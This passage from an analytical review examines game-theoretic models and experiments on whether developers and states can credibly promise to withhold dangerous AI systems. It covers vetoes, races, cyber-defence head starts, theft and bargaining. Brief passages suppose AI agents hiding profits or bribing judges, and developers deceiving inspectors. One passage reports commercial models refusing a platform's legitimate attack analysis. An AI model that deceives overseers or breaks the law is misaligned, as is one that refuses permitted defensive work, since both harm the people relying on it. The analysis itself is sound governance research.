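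Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips so that people could go on using existing AI systems. But a country that abandoned the agreement might then be able to build a dangerous system quickly. Building one might take a decade or more if the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would also mean giving up useful AI systems and the American lead, and that it currently has no political support. The plan comes too late for a holder that already has a dangerous system, because it mainly restricts training. Scher and colleagues say that controls on the use of such a system would have to be more invasive.

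### When release needs both parties' consent

Under a mutual veto, the counterpart in the base game blocks release and has no reason to take preventive action, so both parties get 0. The holder should welcome this, since it would otherwise get −3. But if bypassing the veto would reduce its payoff by less than 4, the holder will bypass it.

Now suppose defences have improved and release would be worth 4 to the holder and 2 to the counterpart. Either can still refuse, so they have to agree on how to divide a total gain of 6. If they divide it equally, each gets 3, so the holder pays the counterpart 1. If the counterpart can make a final offer, it can demand almost 4 and leave the holder with almost nothing. If the holder makes the final offer, it can demand almost 2 from the counterpart.

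So far the veto has only moved money from one party to the other, because the release goes ahead in every case. But a veto that prevents dangerous releases can also discourage the work that would make a release safe. Suppose the release is safe only if the holder first spends 3.5 on safeguards. If the holder could keep its whole gain of 4, it would build them and come out 0.5 ahead. If it expects to end up with an equal share of 3, it would lose 0.5, so it doesn't build them, and the parties miss out on a joint gain of 2.5. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

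The parties could solve this by settling the terms before the holder spends anything. For example, the counterpart could promise to consent without payment if the safeguards pass a particular test. The holder would then keep its 4, so it would build the safeguards. But once the holder has spent the money, the counterpart will be tempted to demand a payment anyway, so this works only if the counterpart's promise is credible.

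Bargaining can also fail because the counterpart doesn't know how much the holder would gain. Suppose the counterpart thinks release is worth 4 to the holder with 60 per cent probability and 1 otherwise. The counterpart would gain 2 from release and can make one final demand for payment. If it asks for just under 1, the holder pays in either case and the counterpart gets about 3. If it asks for just under 4, the holder pays only if its gain is 4, but the counterpart gets about 3.6 on average. It therefore asks for the larger amount, which blocks a release that would have benefited both 40 per cent of the time.

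More vetoes would further weaken the holder's incentive to build safeguards. If two governments each had a veto and the three parties divided the gain of 6 equally, the holder would get only 2 and would build only safeguards that cost less than 2. Scher and colleagues want few states to have a say in changing the agreement they propose, so that it can adapt quickly.

### Sharing technology to keep a rival out of the race

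All these devices need somebody to enforce them. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, look for a pact that two rival states would keep without any outside authority. In their model, the states are racing towards a breakthrough in AI, and neither knows how many more discoveries the breakthrough will take. Research costs money, produces discoveries at random and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the pact, the trailing state (the laggard) stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching again, the pact ends and the race resumes.

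The leader gains because it is sure to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research, and both avoid the accidents that the laggard would have caused.

Whether the leader and the laggard keep the pact depends on how far apart they are. In one example that Stafford and Trager plot, the pact works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. When the leader is only one ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of winning. When the leader is three or more ahead, it stops sharing because it will probably win anyway. This narrow range appears when ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable and a great deal depends on winning. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far behind gives up even without a pact. High stakes can help sustain the pact, because they give the leader a reason to avoid a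 race. When Stafford and Trager make losing the race only a quarter as bad, the pact fails at every gap.

Paying the laggard money to stay out of the race can fail because the leader keeps all its discoveries to itself and the gap grows. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to compete, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to rejoin the race before then, so the deal unravels like a promise with a known end date. If the leader shares technology instead, the laggard always stays close enough to threaten to race.

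Payment can work when discoveries are rare, because the payments may last long enough to satisfy the laggard. In some cases it works when sharing technology doesn't. Sharing works better when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which the pact holds even though the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons objected to a draft that gave them nothing in return for not acquiring any, and the final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. This is good evidence that sharing technology can win agreement, but weaker evidence that sharing is safe, because some studies they cite find that states given civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

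The pact lets the laggard respond if the leader cheats. This solves a problem in the base game, where the counterpart gives up its chance to act by accepting the promise. But the model ends at the breakthrough, when the leader gets its prize and the laggard suffers its loss. The pact restrains the laggard's research and does not limit what the leader does with the system it builds. Giving a rival advanced models would also be a release to a selected user, so the leader would have to choose carefully what to share.

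### Voluntary pledges backed by sanctions

A government might require every developer to promise restraint, or let developers choose whether to promise and punish only those that break their word. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares these approaches in a simulated population of 100 developers. The developers race in pairs for a large prize, and each tends to copy those that are doing better. Safe development is slower and more expensive. Unsafe development may cause a disaster, in which case the developer loses everything it has gained.

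Suppose unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. When the risk of disaster is below a third, a pair of unsafe developers does better than a safe pair, so unsafe development is better for everyone in the model. When the risk is above about 78 per cent, developers learn to be safe without any rules. In between, everyone would do better if all were safe, but unsafe development spreads because it gives each developer an advantage over safe rivals.

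In Han and colleagues' model, pairs of developers can agree to be safe before they start. If one breaks the agreement, an outside institution can slow it down, or the other developer can, losing some of its own speed. Developers that refuse to sign aren't punished, but willing signers respond to a refusal by developing unsafely too. In the simulations, openly unsafe developers dominate when the risk is low. When the risk is in the lower part of the middle range, developers that sign, keep the agreement and punish cheats take over. Punishing all unsafe development suppresses useful risk-taking when the risk is low, so the voluntary scheme does better. It also doesn't require the regulator to know how high the risk is. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, the scheme works less well, and some developers sign the agreement and then break it.

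These results depend on the model's assumption that a disaster destroys only the unsafe developer's own gains and harms no one else. If a release would lower a counterpart's payoff by 10, the outcome that is best for the developers may be very bad overall. Leaving non-signers unpunished is also risky, because a holder that intends to release the system has a strong reason not to sign. In the base game, the counterpart would respond to a refusal with preventive action, and a voluntary pledge can protect the counterpart only if a threat of that kind remains.

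### When AI agents carry out the agreement

A penalty depends on the holder's agents paying what the holder owes. By the time the promise matters, many of those agents may be AI systems that don't yet exist. Suppose two developers are negotiating a deal in which whichever builds a very powerful system first will share its profits. If the winner's AI agents were willing to break the law, they could hide the profits from the courts or bribe the judge. The other developer can foresee this and may refuse to sign. Such agents weaken a penalty in the same way as poor detection.

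One reply is that developers could build AI agents to obey the law, and show each other that they had done so before signing. Patell and Guest mention a similar idea for states, in which AI systems would follow treaties that protect other countries' sovereignty. If inspectors can tell that a system will obey the law, they might also be able to check directly that it won't harm the other party. But because the law already exists, relying on it would save the parties from negotiating a new definition of harm. Under either approach, a holder that would cheat without inspections also has a reason to deceive the inspectors, so much of the difficulty would shift from enforcement to inspection.

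Leskelä considers how AI systems might make their commitments to each other easier to check. They could read each other's code, but systems built with current methods are about as hard to read as brains. They could jointly build a much more powerful system to judge whether each of them is sincere, but running it might use more resources than the agreements were worth. They could also rely on chains of trust. If A and B share components and B and C have a long history together, A and C can deal through B. This takes fewer resources, but it works only where such links exist. Leskelä concludes that every method has serious drawbacks, though a combination might work.

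### The price of being able to commit

A device strong enough to stop a harmful release will also stop one that has become beneficial. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that release will one day be safe and worth 4 to the holder and 2 to the counterpart. Permanently deleting the system then loses the holder 1 and the counterpart 0.5 on average. The holder would lose 3 from preventive action, so deletion is still worthwhile if nothing weaker would convince the counterpart. If a safe release would instead be worth 20 to the holder, its expected loss from deletion is 5, and it would rather face preventive action, provided it could still release the system later.

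The power to commit can also be used for extortion. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a game in which one player has a coin and the other can destroy them both. Normally the owner keeps the coin, because the other player wouldn't carry out a threat to destroy them both. But if the other player can first set up a machine that will do so unless the owner gives up the coin, the owner hands it over. In the release game, a holder could similarly bind itself to release the system unless the counterpart paid. The counterpart would pay at most 2 while it could still take preventive action, and up to 10 once it no longer could.

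Even a device meant to build trust can have this weakness. Landis and Schwartzbach analyse two escrow schemes that hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one, a seller that can make irrevocable commitments can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that did arrive and so lose a deposit. The other resists such attacks. There is an efficient way to check for the weakness in two-player games where both players see every move, but with more players the check can become computationally intractable.

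A holder that can bind itself may also become a target of coercion. Patell and Guest warn that if the United States could make reliable promises about its AI systems, adversaries might try to force it into making unreasonable ones. They suggest developing devices that work only for reasonable demands, such as respect for other countries' sovereignty.

Leskelä is more optimistic about extortion, because many methods of proving a commitment need the other party's cooperation. Someone who expects a threat can refuse to help verify it, and a kidnapper can't make an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. The exception is a simple automatic device, which can make a threat believable without the victim's help.

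## What the two-party models assume, and what changes without it

The games discussed so far have one holder, one counterpart and a system that nobody can use unless the holder releases it. They also treat a company or a government as a single person who reasons correctly about the other side. Real developers have competitors and boards of directors, and someone could steal their systems. Some of the earlier conclusions change once the models include these complications.

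### A rival that can release first

Suppose that withholding a system earns its holder 1 a year, that the holder values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, and that releasing the system is worth 4. With no competitor, withholding is worth 10 in total, so the holder keeps its promise. Suppose instead that a competitor has a 25 per cent chance each year of releasing a similar system, after which the holder's income ends and releasing its own system is worth only 1. Withholding is then worth about 3.8, so the holder releases now. The promise fails once the competitor's yearly chance of release rises above about 22 per cent, even though the preferences of the holder and the counterpart have not changed.

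Competition can make firms release AI systems much earlier. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, models two firms whose systems become better and less harmful the longer they develop them. In its numerical example, the first firm to release takes 70 per cent of the market. A firm without competitors would wait 2.4 units of time and release at 91 per cent of its system's potential quality. With one competitor, the first release comes at 0.38 units and 32 per cent of potential quality, because a firm that waited longer would let the other release first. By the same formula, adding a third firm would move the first release to about 0.17 units.

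If both firms waited until 2.4, each would earn about two-thirds more. But a firm that released just before the other would take 70 per cent of the market instead of half, so the penalty for breaking a promise to wait must be at least 40 per cent of what a firm earns by keeping it. Qi finds that costless promises leave the release date unchanged and that credible ones can delay it. But the proof assumes that a credible promise rules out an early release, so the result shows how much such a promise would be worth to the firms without explaining how they could make one.

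Two of Qi's other conclusions look wrong. Qi says that both firms release together at time 0.38, and treats clusters of real launches as confirmation. But in the example, a firm would earn 0.15 by releasing with its rival and 0.21 by letting the rival go first and waiting until 2.4. Qi also argues that a compulsory wait after a firm declares its system finished would lower quality, because development stops during the wait and firms would declare earlier to compensate. But under Qi's own profit formula, the wait reduces the leader's and the follower's profits in the same proportion, so neither has a reason to declare earlier. A promise to wait a fixed time after an announcement is therefore less self-defeating than Qi suggests.

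A competitor with no hope of leading can also be a threat. Qi notes that a slower firm that earns its money elsewhere may publish its model's weights to reduce the leader's advantage. The leader expects this and hurries to sell its system first.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, models a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation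 appear only when the model includes accumulating risks to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared danger does nothing to slow the race. In Tan's model, the first state to deploy AGI wins everything, but if the system is misaligned, the disaster harms both states equally. Suppose the system is worth 2, deploying it costs 1, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each state 10. On average, going first is worth

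0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −1.4

while letting the other state go first is worth −0.2 × 10 = −2. Each state would rather go first, although it expects to lose by doing so. If the disaster cost each state 100, the figures would be −19.4 and −20, and going first would still be better by 0.6. The disaster costs a state the same whoever deploys, so it drops out of the comparison. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the suicide region. In the example, it covers systems worth between 1.25 and 3.75, and with a disaster of 100 it extends to 26.25.

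This result depends on the assumption that the other state will deploy if this one doesn't. If both hold back, both get 0, which is much better than −1.4. If a state could go first but isn't sure what its rival will do, it gains by deploying only if it thinks the rival is more than 70 per cent likely to deploy. When the loss from the disaster is 100, that threshold rises to 97 per cent. A larger disaster therefore does encourage restraint, unless each state is almost certain that the other will deploy.

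Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race has already begun, so each side expects the other to accelerate. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the loss from misalignment would exceed the gain from going first. Still, Tan has good reason to doubt that restraint would last. In the model, research makes the system steadily safer, so at some point deployment becomes worthwhile. If both states can foresee that date, each wants to deploy just before the other, and the promise can fail at each earlier date in turn, as it did when both sides knew that the holder's income would stop in year ten.

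A state that believes it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to go first. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 20 per cent chance of disaster and its rival's has a 30 per cent chance. If a disaster is worth −100, letting the rival go first is now worth −30, so the state deploys if it thinks the rival is more than about 65 per cent likely to deploy. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium, and it grows with the size of the disaster. If each state thinks it is the more careful one, both hurry, even though at least one of them is mistaken.

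The remedy is to impose a loss only on the side that releases. Tan proposes liability for the first to deploy, or an agreement to share the prize. In the example with a disaster of 10, giving the loser 40 per cent of the system's value would eliminate the suicide region. But the winner would have to hand over that share after it had become dominant, and nobody could collect damages after a disaster that destroyed the courts. Tan accepts the point about damages but thinks the prospect of liability would still deter unsafe deployment.

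### Defenders and attackers outside the promise

In the base game, release only harms the counterpart. In cybersecurity, it also helps people who protect computer systems, so withholding a model from everyone can do harm. *The Oracle's Gambit* models a laboratory, a defender that repairs software flaws and an attacker that exploits them. The laboratory can release a new AI model to both at once, withhold it from both, or give it to the defender first.

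Every week, the defender and the attacker each attempt one step on one flaw, and each side's chance of success depends on its AI model. The attacker has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and send it out. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to work out what the flaw was.

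Nobody can observe these weekly chances directly, so the paper uses estimates from a panel of five simulated experts who read published test results. All five were the same language model, GPT-5.1, playing different roles. For example, the panel estimated the attacker's chance of turning a known flaw into a working exploit at 14 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 26 per cent with its successor, Claude Mythos Preview. The defender's chance of writing a patch rose less, from 24 to 31 per cent.

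Giving both sides a better model barely helps the defender, because the defender has more steps to complete than the attacker and users install patches no faster. When both sides move from GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, to Mythos Preview, the defender's payoff rises only from −13.79 to −13.22, while the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender gains more from a head start. In the main example, with two flaws, the laboratory's best choice is to give the defender Mythos Preview 24 weeks before the attacker. This raises the defender's payoff by 3.48 compared with a public release and lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27.

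A head start also remains the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of runs when the weekly chances vary within the panel's range of disagreement. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the range reflects differences between five roles played by one language model and would not reflect any error that all five shared.

The game assumes the laboratory will keep to the head start it announces, which is a more serious problem for a defender. The laboratory chooses the length once, at the beginning, and can't change it. Its payoff is the defender's payoff minus 0.05 for every week of delay, so it gives the defender's gains full weight and loses 1.2 by waiting 24 weeks. A laboratory that gave those gains less than about a third of their full weight would prefer an immediate public release to waiting 24 weeks.

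Even a laboratory that cared about the defender as much as the model assumes might later want to shorten the head start. Suppose that 12 weeks into a 24-week head start, the remaining 12 weeks are worth 1 to the defender and would cost the laboratory 0.6, so the laboratory waits. If a competitor then launches a similar product and doubles the cost of delay to 1.2, waiting costs more than it is worth to the defender, and the laboratory releases the model. The defender, which may have been holding back a patch so that attackers could not study it, now faces a stronger attacker sooner than it planned. Shortening the head start would be harmless only if the defender had finished early.

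In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) proposes tying public release to concrete results, such as the patches defenders have tested and the systems they have protected. This makes more sense than a fixed date because it ends the delay when the defenders' work is done. More broadly, Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. A state agency might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers or use a foreign model, while a small hospital can do none of these.

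In Commey's illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers take just over a year on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take about 17 months. After one year, a sophisticated attacker has a 61 per cent chance of having found one, and an ordinary defender has a 50 per cent chance. Releasing the model at the start would therefore have raised the attacker's chance of having the capability by 39 percentage points and the defender's by 50. Amateur attackers, who have almost no other route, would have gained nearly 100 points. Whether release is good on balance depends on how long withholding delays each group and what each would do with the model.

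Substitutes also reduce the counterpart's loss from a release. Suppose 6 of the base game's loss of 10 comes from sophisticated attackers and 4 from amateurs. If the sophisticated attackers have a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute anyway, the holder's release adds a loss of only about 6.3. The counterpart can then accept the promise when the chance that the holder is aggressive is as high as 32 per cent, rather than 20 per cent. It has less reason to take preventive action, but it also gains less from a kept promise.

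A head start works only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, Commey gives the probability of success as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average, and the 24-week head start from *The Oracle's Gambit* would succeed about 58 per cent of the time. If defenders took two years on average and attackers three months, even an endless head start would succeed only one time in nine.

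Commey also compares four policies: controlled access, a head start followed by release of the weights, immediate release of the weights with safeguards, and immediate release with few restrictions. In the baseline, the head start narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards comes first in 44 per cent, the head start in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and immediate release with few restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access, for example, comes first in 8 per cent of combinations with the narrowest ranges of values and in 32 per cent with the widest.

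Like *The Oracle's Gambit*, Commey's model assumes that the laboratory keeps to its announced policy, but Commey does discuss the laboratory's incentives. Controlled access brings in subscriptions and keeps customers dependent, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A laboratory that profits this way has a good reason to keep a promise not to publish its weights, so the promise is easier to believe. For the same reason, its restraint is poor evidence that withholding the weights benefits the public.

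### Companies and governments as groups

The models assume that each party has one set of preferences. In a company, investors may want a release that the safety staff oppose, and the outcome depends on who can carry it out. Suppose that ten employees can each copy the weights and that each independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is then 18 per cent. If a release instead needed three people to agree, and each would independently agree 30 per cent of the time, the chance of a release would be under 3 per cent. But colleagues who depend on the same investors don't decide independently, so the true figure would be closer to 30 per cent.

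Penalties also have to affect the people who make the decision. If a release raises an executive's bonus this year and the court fines the company three years later, the executive may have left by then, and even a fine that exceeds the company's gain would not deter them. A deposit made earlier might deter them if they had to explain its loss to the board straight away.

Disagreement inside the company sometimes helps the counterpart. If a release would drive away researchers who are worth 2 to the company, the company's gain from releasing falls from 4 to 2, and a penalty of 2 is enough to deter it. Staff who care about the promise can enforce part of it, provided they would really leave and the company couldn't easily replace them. New leaders can undo this by hiring people who share their aims, which is one way the holder's type can shift.

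Governments are divided too. According to Commey, the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported publishing model weights but also called for stronger controls on rivals' access to computing power. An intelligence agency might want access to a system that the agency that protects hospitals would rather keep in testing. The developer can then deal with whichever agency is friendlier.

A divided government may also find it harder to make credible threats. Suppose punishing a breach requires the approval of two agencies, and each would independently approve 70 per cent of the time. The developer would then face punishment only about half the time, so the penalty would have to be about twice as large as a certain one to deter a breach equally well. The same division makes the government less likely to take hasty preventive action, which benefits a developer that intends to keep its word.

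### Theft, copying and partial access

A penalty can change what the holder chooses to do, but it doesn't stop somebody else from stealing the weights and publishing them. Suppose the counterpart is certain the holder will keep its promise but thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a thief will publish the weights. That is above the 20 per cent risk of release it can tolerate in the base game, so it acts. In this case, the holder would reassure the counterpart more by improving its security than by offering a larger deposit.

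A holder that expects its model to be stolen also has less reason to keep its promise. If it thinks the model will be on the internet within a year, it may prefer to sell access while the model is still worth something. The risk of theft then has the same effect as the risk that a competitor might release first.

Stopping one route to a substitute may not delay attackers much, because the rates of independent routes add up in Commey's model. Suppose theft contributes 0.1 a year to the total of 0.95, and rival releases, copying through a hosted service and other sources contribute the rest. Perfect security against theft would then lengthen the average time to a substitute only from about 12.6 months to 14.1. Such security would matter much more for an AI model far ahead of every alternative, because theft might then be the only quick route.

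Commey cites some evidence about how long such a lead lasts. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that leading open-weight systems perform about as well in cybersecurity as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. A 24-week head start is about five and a half months, so a comparable open model might appear before it ended. But Commey warns that this lag does not measure how long attackers need to obtain and use a substitute. The estimate also comes from a single evaluator, covers only cybersecurity, and rests partly on unpublished internal tests.

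Access can also be a matter of degree. Published weights are little use to somebody who can't run them. When the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended using at least 64 specialised chips. A hosted model may be easy to reach but refuse to do the work. After a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face that month, its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with an open model on their own computers. A promise to give defenders early access therefore has to cover what the system will do for them as well as whether they can log in.

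Qi models partial release as a choice of breadth between 0 and 1, with both sales and harm proportional to breadth. A firm can release narrowly, learn about the risks, and then expand or withdraw. This is most useful when the risks are very uncertain, but competition shortens the narrow phase because a firm that stays small gives up sales. Assuming that harm is proportional to breadth is reasonable for a hosted service whose users each do a little damage. The assumption fails when a firm releases model weights, because one customer who publishes a copy can turn a narrow release into a complete one. It can also fail for a hosted service if a single capable attacker would do most of the harm.

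### When expectations don't match

As in the game with yearly income, trust and distrust can both be equilibria even if everyone knows the payoffs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* uses the game Stag Hunt as an example. In a version with two laboratories, each gets 3 if both withhold their systems and 1 if both release. If only one releases, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Both withholding and both releasing are equilibria. Each laboratory should withhold if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so, but it can't determine that likelihood from the payoffs alone.

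A promise is more likely to be credible here than in the base game. If the other laboratory believes it and withholds, the promising laboratory gets 3 by keeping its promise and 2 by breaking it. But a laboratory that has decided to release would make the same promise, because its payoff rises from 1 to 2 if the other withholds. The promise can still help by giving both laboratories an obvious outcome to expect, especially if each already thinks the other is inclined to withhold.

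Expectations also matter after a move that nobody foresaw. Bayes's rule can't be applied after an action that had zero probability, because that would mean dividing zero by zero. Suppose every holder is expected to deposit 4, but one offers only 1. If the counterpart accepted, an aggressive holder could release the system, lose the deposit and still be 3 ahead. A restrained holder would get its deposit back whether it deposited 4 or 1, so it seems to have no reason to offer less. The counterpart can reasonably conclude that the holder offering 1 is aggressive.

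The conclusion is less clear if tying up money is expensive. If it costs 5 per cent of the deposit, a restrained holder saves 0.15 by offering 1 instead of 4, so both types could gain from the smaller offer. The counterpart might see that offer as thrift and accept it, or as a warning and take preventive action. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows either belief. This is a particular problem for AI because governments have little precedent for deposits or inspections from which to judge what a normal offer looks like.

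The players may not reach an equilibrium. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) describes two AI systems that can bind themselves before they negotiate. Each eventually commits to a program, a procedure that can make its demands depend on the other's program. Before that, each can make partial commitments, gather information, or refuse to learn what the other has committed to. They don't have to act at the same time, and their predictions about each other may be wrong.

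For example, suppose the two are dividing something worth 10. If both stay flexible, each gets 5. If one binds itself to take no less than 7, a flexible opponent settles for 3. If both bind themselves to 7, they fight and get nothing. Binding is the better choice for a party that thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to stay flexible. If each puts that chance at 80 per cent, both bind themselves and get nothing. Each chose sensibly given its beliefs, but the beliefs were wrong, so the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium.

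Fully credible commitments caused this failure. A developer and a government could fail in the same way if the developer bound itself to release a system unless the government paid, and the government bound itself to shut the developer down unless it deleted the system. Conditional programs might avoid the clash by lowering their demands when they detected it, but each side would then be tempted to exploit the other's flexibility.

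DiGiovanni's model is a framework for thinking about such cases, but it doesn't prove that AI systems will fail to reach equilibrium. It also makes the strong assumptions that all commitments are fully credible, there is no private information, and only two systems interact at a time, and it leaves out the human developers' choices. DiGiovanni doubts that adding private information or less credible commitments would change which measures against conflict look most promising. For a promise not to release a system, however, credibility is usually the first question, so the framework is more useful for a holder that can already bind itself than for one that can't.

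### What simple models can still show

Modellers know that their assumptions are unrealistic, but they usually reply that a simple model shows which quantities matter. Commey describes the paper's mathematical results as elementary and says their value lies in isolating the quantity that each argument about delay relies on. This is a good defence of the paper's list of what researchers still need to measure, including how long attackers take to find substitutes and how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work. Anyone who claims that withholding a system gains time should be able to give at least a rough figure for how long attackers take to find a substitute.

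A model can also help people decide where to direct their effort. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the defender's payoff depends most on its chances of writing and testing patches. Of the capabilities tested, the attacker's ability to learn from a published patch affects that payoff least. This suggests a laboratory giving defenders early access should help them test patches as well as find flaws. The advice could be sound even if 24 weeks is the wrong length for the head start.

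The best length for the head start depends on an assumed cost of delay and on weekly chances that a language model estimated, so the defence doesn't justify precise answers such as 24 weeks. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks.

A simple model can also be wrong about which quantities matter. Tan concludes that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when states deploy, but it has a large effect once each state allows for the possibility that the other will hold back. Commey's paper is mainly about how quickly different groups find substitutes, but its model also includes the assumed benefits of release and the risk that a controlled system fails. In the paper's tests, these two factors changed the best policy at least as much as the speed of substitution did, which a model without them could not have shown.

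Varying a model's numbers can't reveal the effect of something the model leaves out. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the laboratory has no way to break its promise, so the model can show how a longer head start would affect a defender, but not how large a penalty would make the laboratory honor that head start.

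## Experiments on promises and assurances

In the base game, a holder that gains from release breaks its promise, so the counterpart ignores the promise. In laboratory games with almost the same structure, people keep and believe promises much more often than this reasoning predicts.

### Promises in a trust game

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had pairs of strangers play a game once, for real money, at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Player A can stay out, in which case each player gets $5. If A goes in, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives A $12 five times in six and nothing otherwise. Because of the die, A can't be sure after getting nothing that B took the $14. B gains $4 by taking the $14, which happens to equal the holder's gain from release in the base game. If both players care only about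 money, B will take the $14 and A should stay out, whatever B has said.

In some sessions, B could first send A a written message. Messages raised the share of Bs who chose to roll from 44 to 67 per cent, and the share of As who went in from 56 to 74 per cent. When staying out was worth $7 instead of $5, both players cooperated less, but messages still raised the share of Bs who rolled from 25 to 49 per cent. Each of these groups had fewer than 50 pairs, so the percentages are imprecise, though the increase in rolling was similar in both versions. Messages from A to B did not make B more likely to roll.

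Promises helped predict what B would do. Across both versions, 79 per cent of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who made no promise. The earlier proof that a bare promise changes nothing assumed that every type of holder would make it. Here, 38 of the 52 Bs who rolled had promised to, but only 10 of the 39 who took the $14 had. The other 29 were either unwilling to lie first or did not bother to.

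Some Bs may also have rolled because they had promised. We can't tell how many from the 79 and 33 per cent figures, because Bs chose whether to promise. Comparing sessions with and without the chance to send a message gives better evidence. Over both versions, that chance raised the share of Bs who rolled from 34 to 57 per cent.

### Guilt or keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than they expect. Let τ be the probability that B thinks A assigns to a roll, and let γ be B's sensitivity to guilt. A roll is worth $10 to A on average, so B thinks A expects 10τ, and taking the money causes B guilt of 10γτ. B therefore rolls if

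14 − 10γτ < 10

which means that γτ must be above 0.4. Suppose γ is 0.5. If B thinks A sees a 60 per cent chance of a roll, taking the money is worth 11 to B, so B takes it. If a promise raises that chance to 90 per cent, taking the money is worth only 9.5, so B rolls.

In every version of the experiment, the Bs who rolled gave higher estimates of As' expectations than the Bs who took the money. But this doesn't prove that those beliefs caused the choice, because people who intend to roll may assume that others can predict it.

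Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. In Jena, Germany, 192 students played eight rounds, each with a new partner. The partners exchanged messages, and chance then picked one to choose between the same two options, now in euros. Before the choice, half of the choosers got a different partner, who had exchanged messages with someone else. The choosers knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier conversation, but the partners did not know. A partner who had received a promise therefore had the same reason to expect a roll with or without a switch.

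Choosers who had made a promise rolled 73 per cent of the time for the person they had made it to, but only 54 per cent of the time for a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else. Guilt about expectations would not predict this gap, because the choosers' estimates of what the two partners expected were close, with no statistically significant difference. When the new partner had received no promise, they rolled 52 per cent of the time. Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their own word, beyond any wish to avoid disappointing others.

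A new chief executive who inherits a promise not to release a system is in much the same position as a chooser with a new partner, and those choosers gave almost no weight to a promise someone else had made. The comparison isn't exact, because a company's promise is made in the company's name, and the choosers had no connection with the people whose promises they inherited. Still, the result is a reason not to count on a founder's personal sense of obligation to hold the company to its promise after the founder has left.

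### Why the theory predicts too little honesty

The backward reasoning counted only money. If breaking a promise feels as bad to B as losing $5, that feeling acts as a penalty of 5, which outweighs the gain of 4, so B does best to keep the promise. The experiments therefore don't contradict the logic of the base game, but they show that many people impose such a penalty on themselves.

The penalty doesn't seem to come from fear of the experimenter's opinion. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a rerun of the trust game under a double-blind procedure, meant to remove concern about what an outsider would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

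Threats may bind the people who make them in a similar way. Tingley and Walter's *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* describes a laboratory game in which defenders could send costless threats to players who might enter their market. The threats deterred opponents in the early periods, and defenders who had made them became more eager to fight.

The two promise experiments don't show how large a temptation people will resist, because both fixed the gain from taking the money at 4. Someone who gives up $4 to keep a promise might not give up $4 million. Choosers also became less generous with practice. In one of Vanberg's statistical models, the chance that a chooser rolled fell by about two percentage points per round.

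Even if the holder were as honest as these players, its promise might not be good enough. In the trust game, compared with a kept promise, A loses $5 by staying out and $10 by trusting a B who takes the money, so trusting B pays if the chance of a broken promise is below 50 per cent. When staying out is worth $7, the limit is 30 per cent. Of the Bs who promised, 21 per cent broke their word, so As did well to believe them. The counterpart in the base game can tolerate only a 20 per cent risk of release, so it would narrowly choose preventive action against a holder this reliable.

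### Whether observers believe a powerful state

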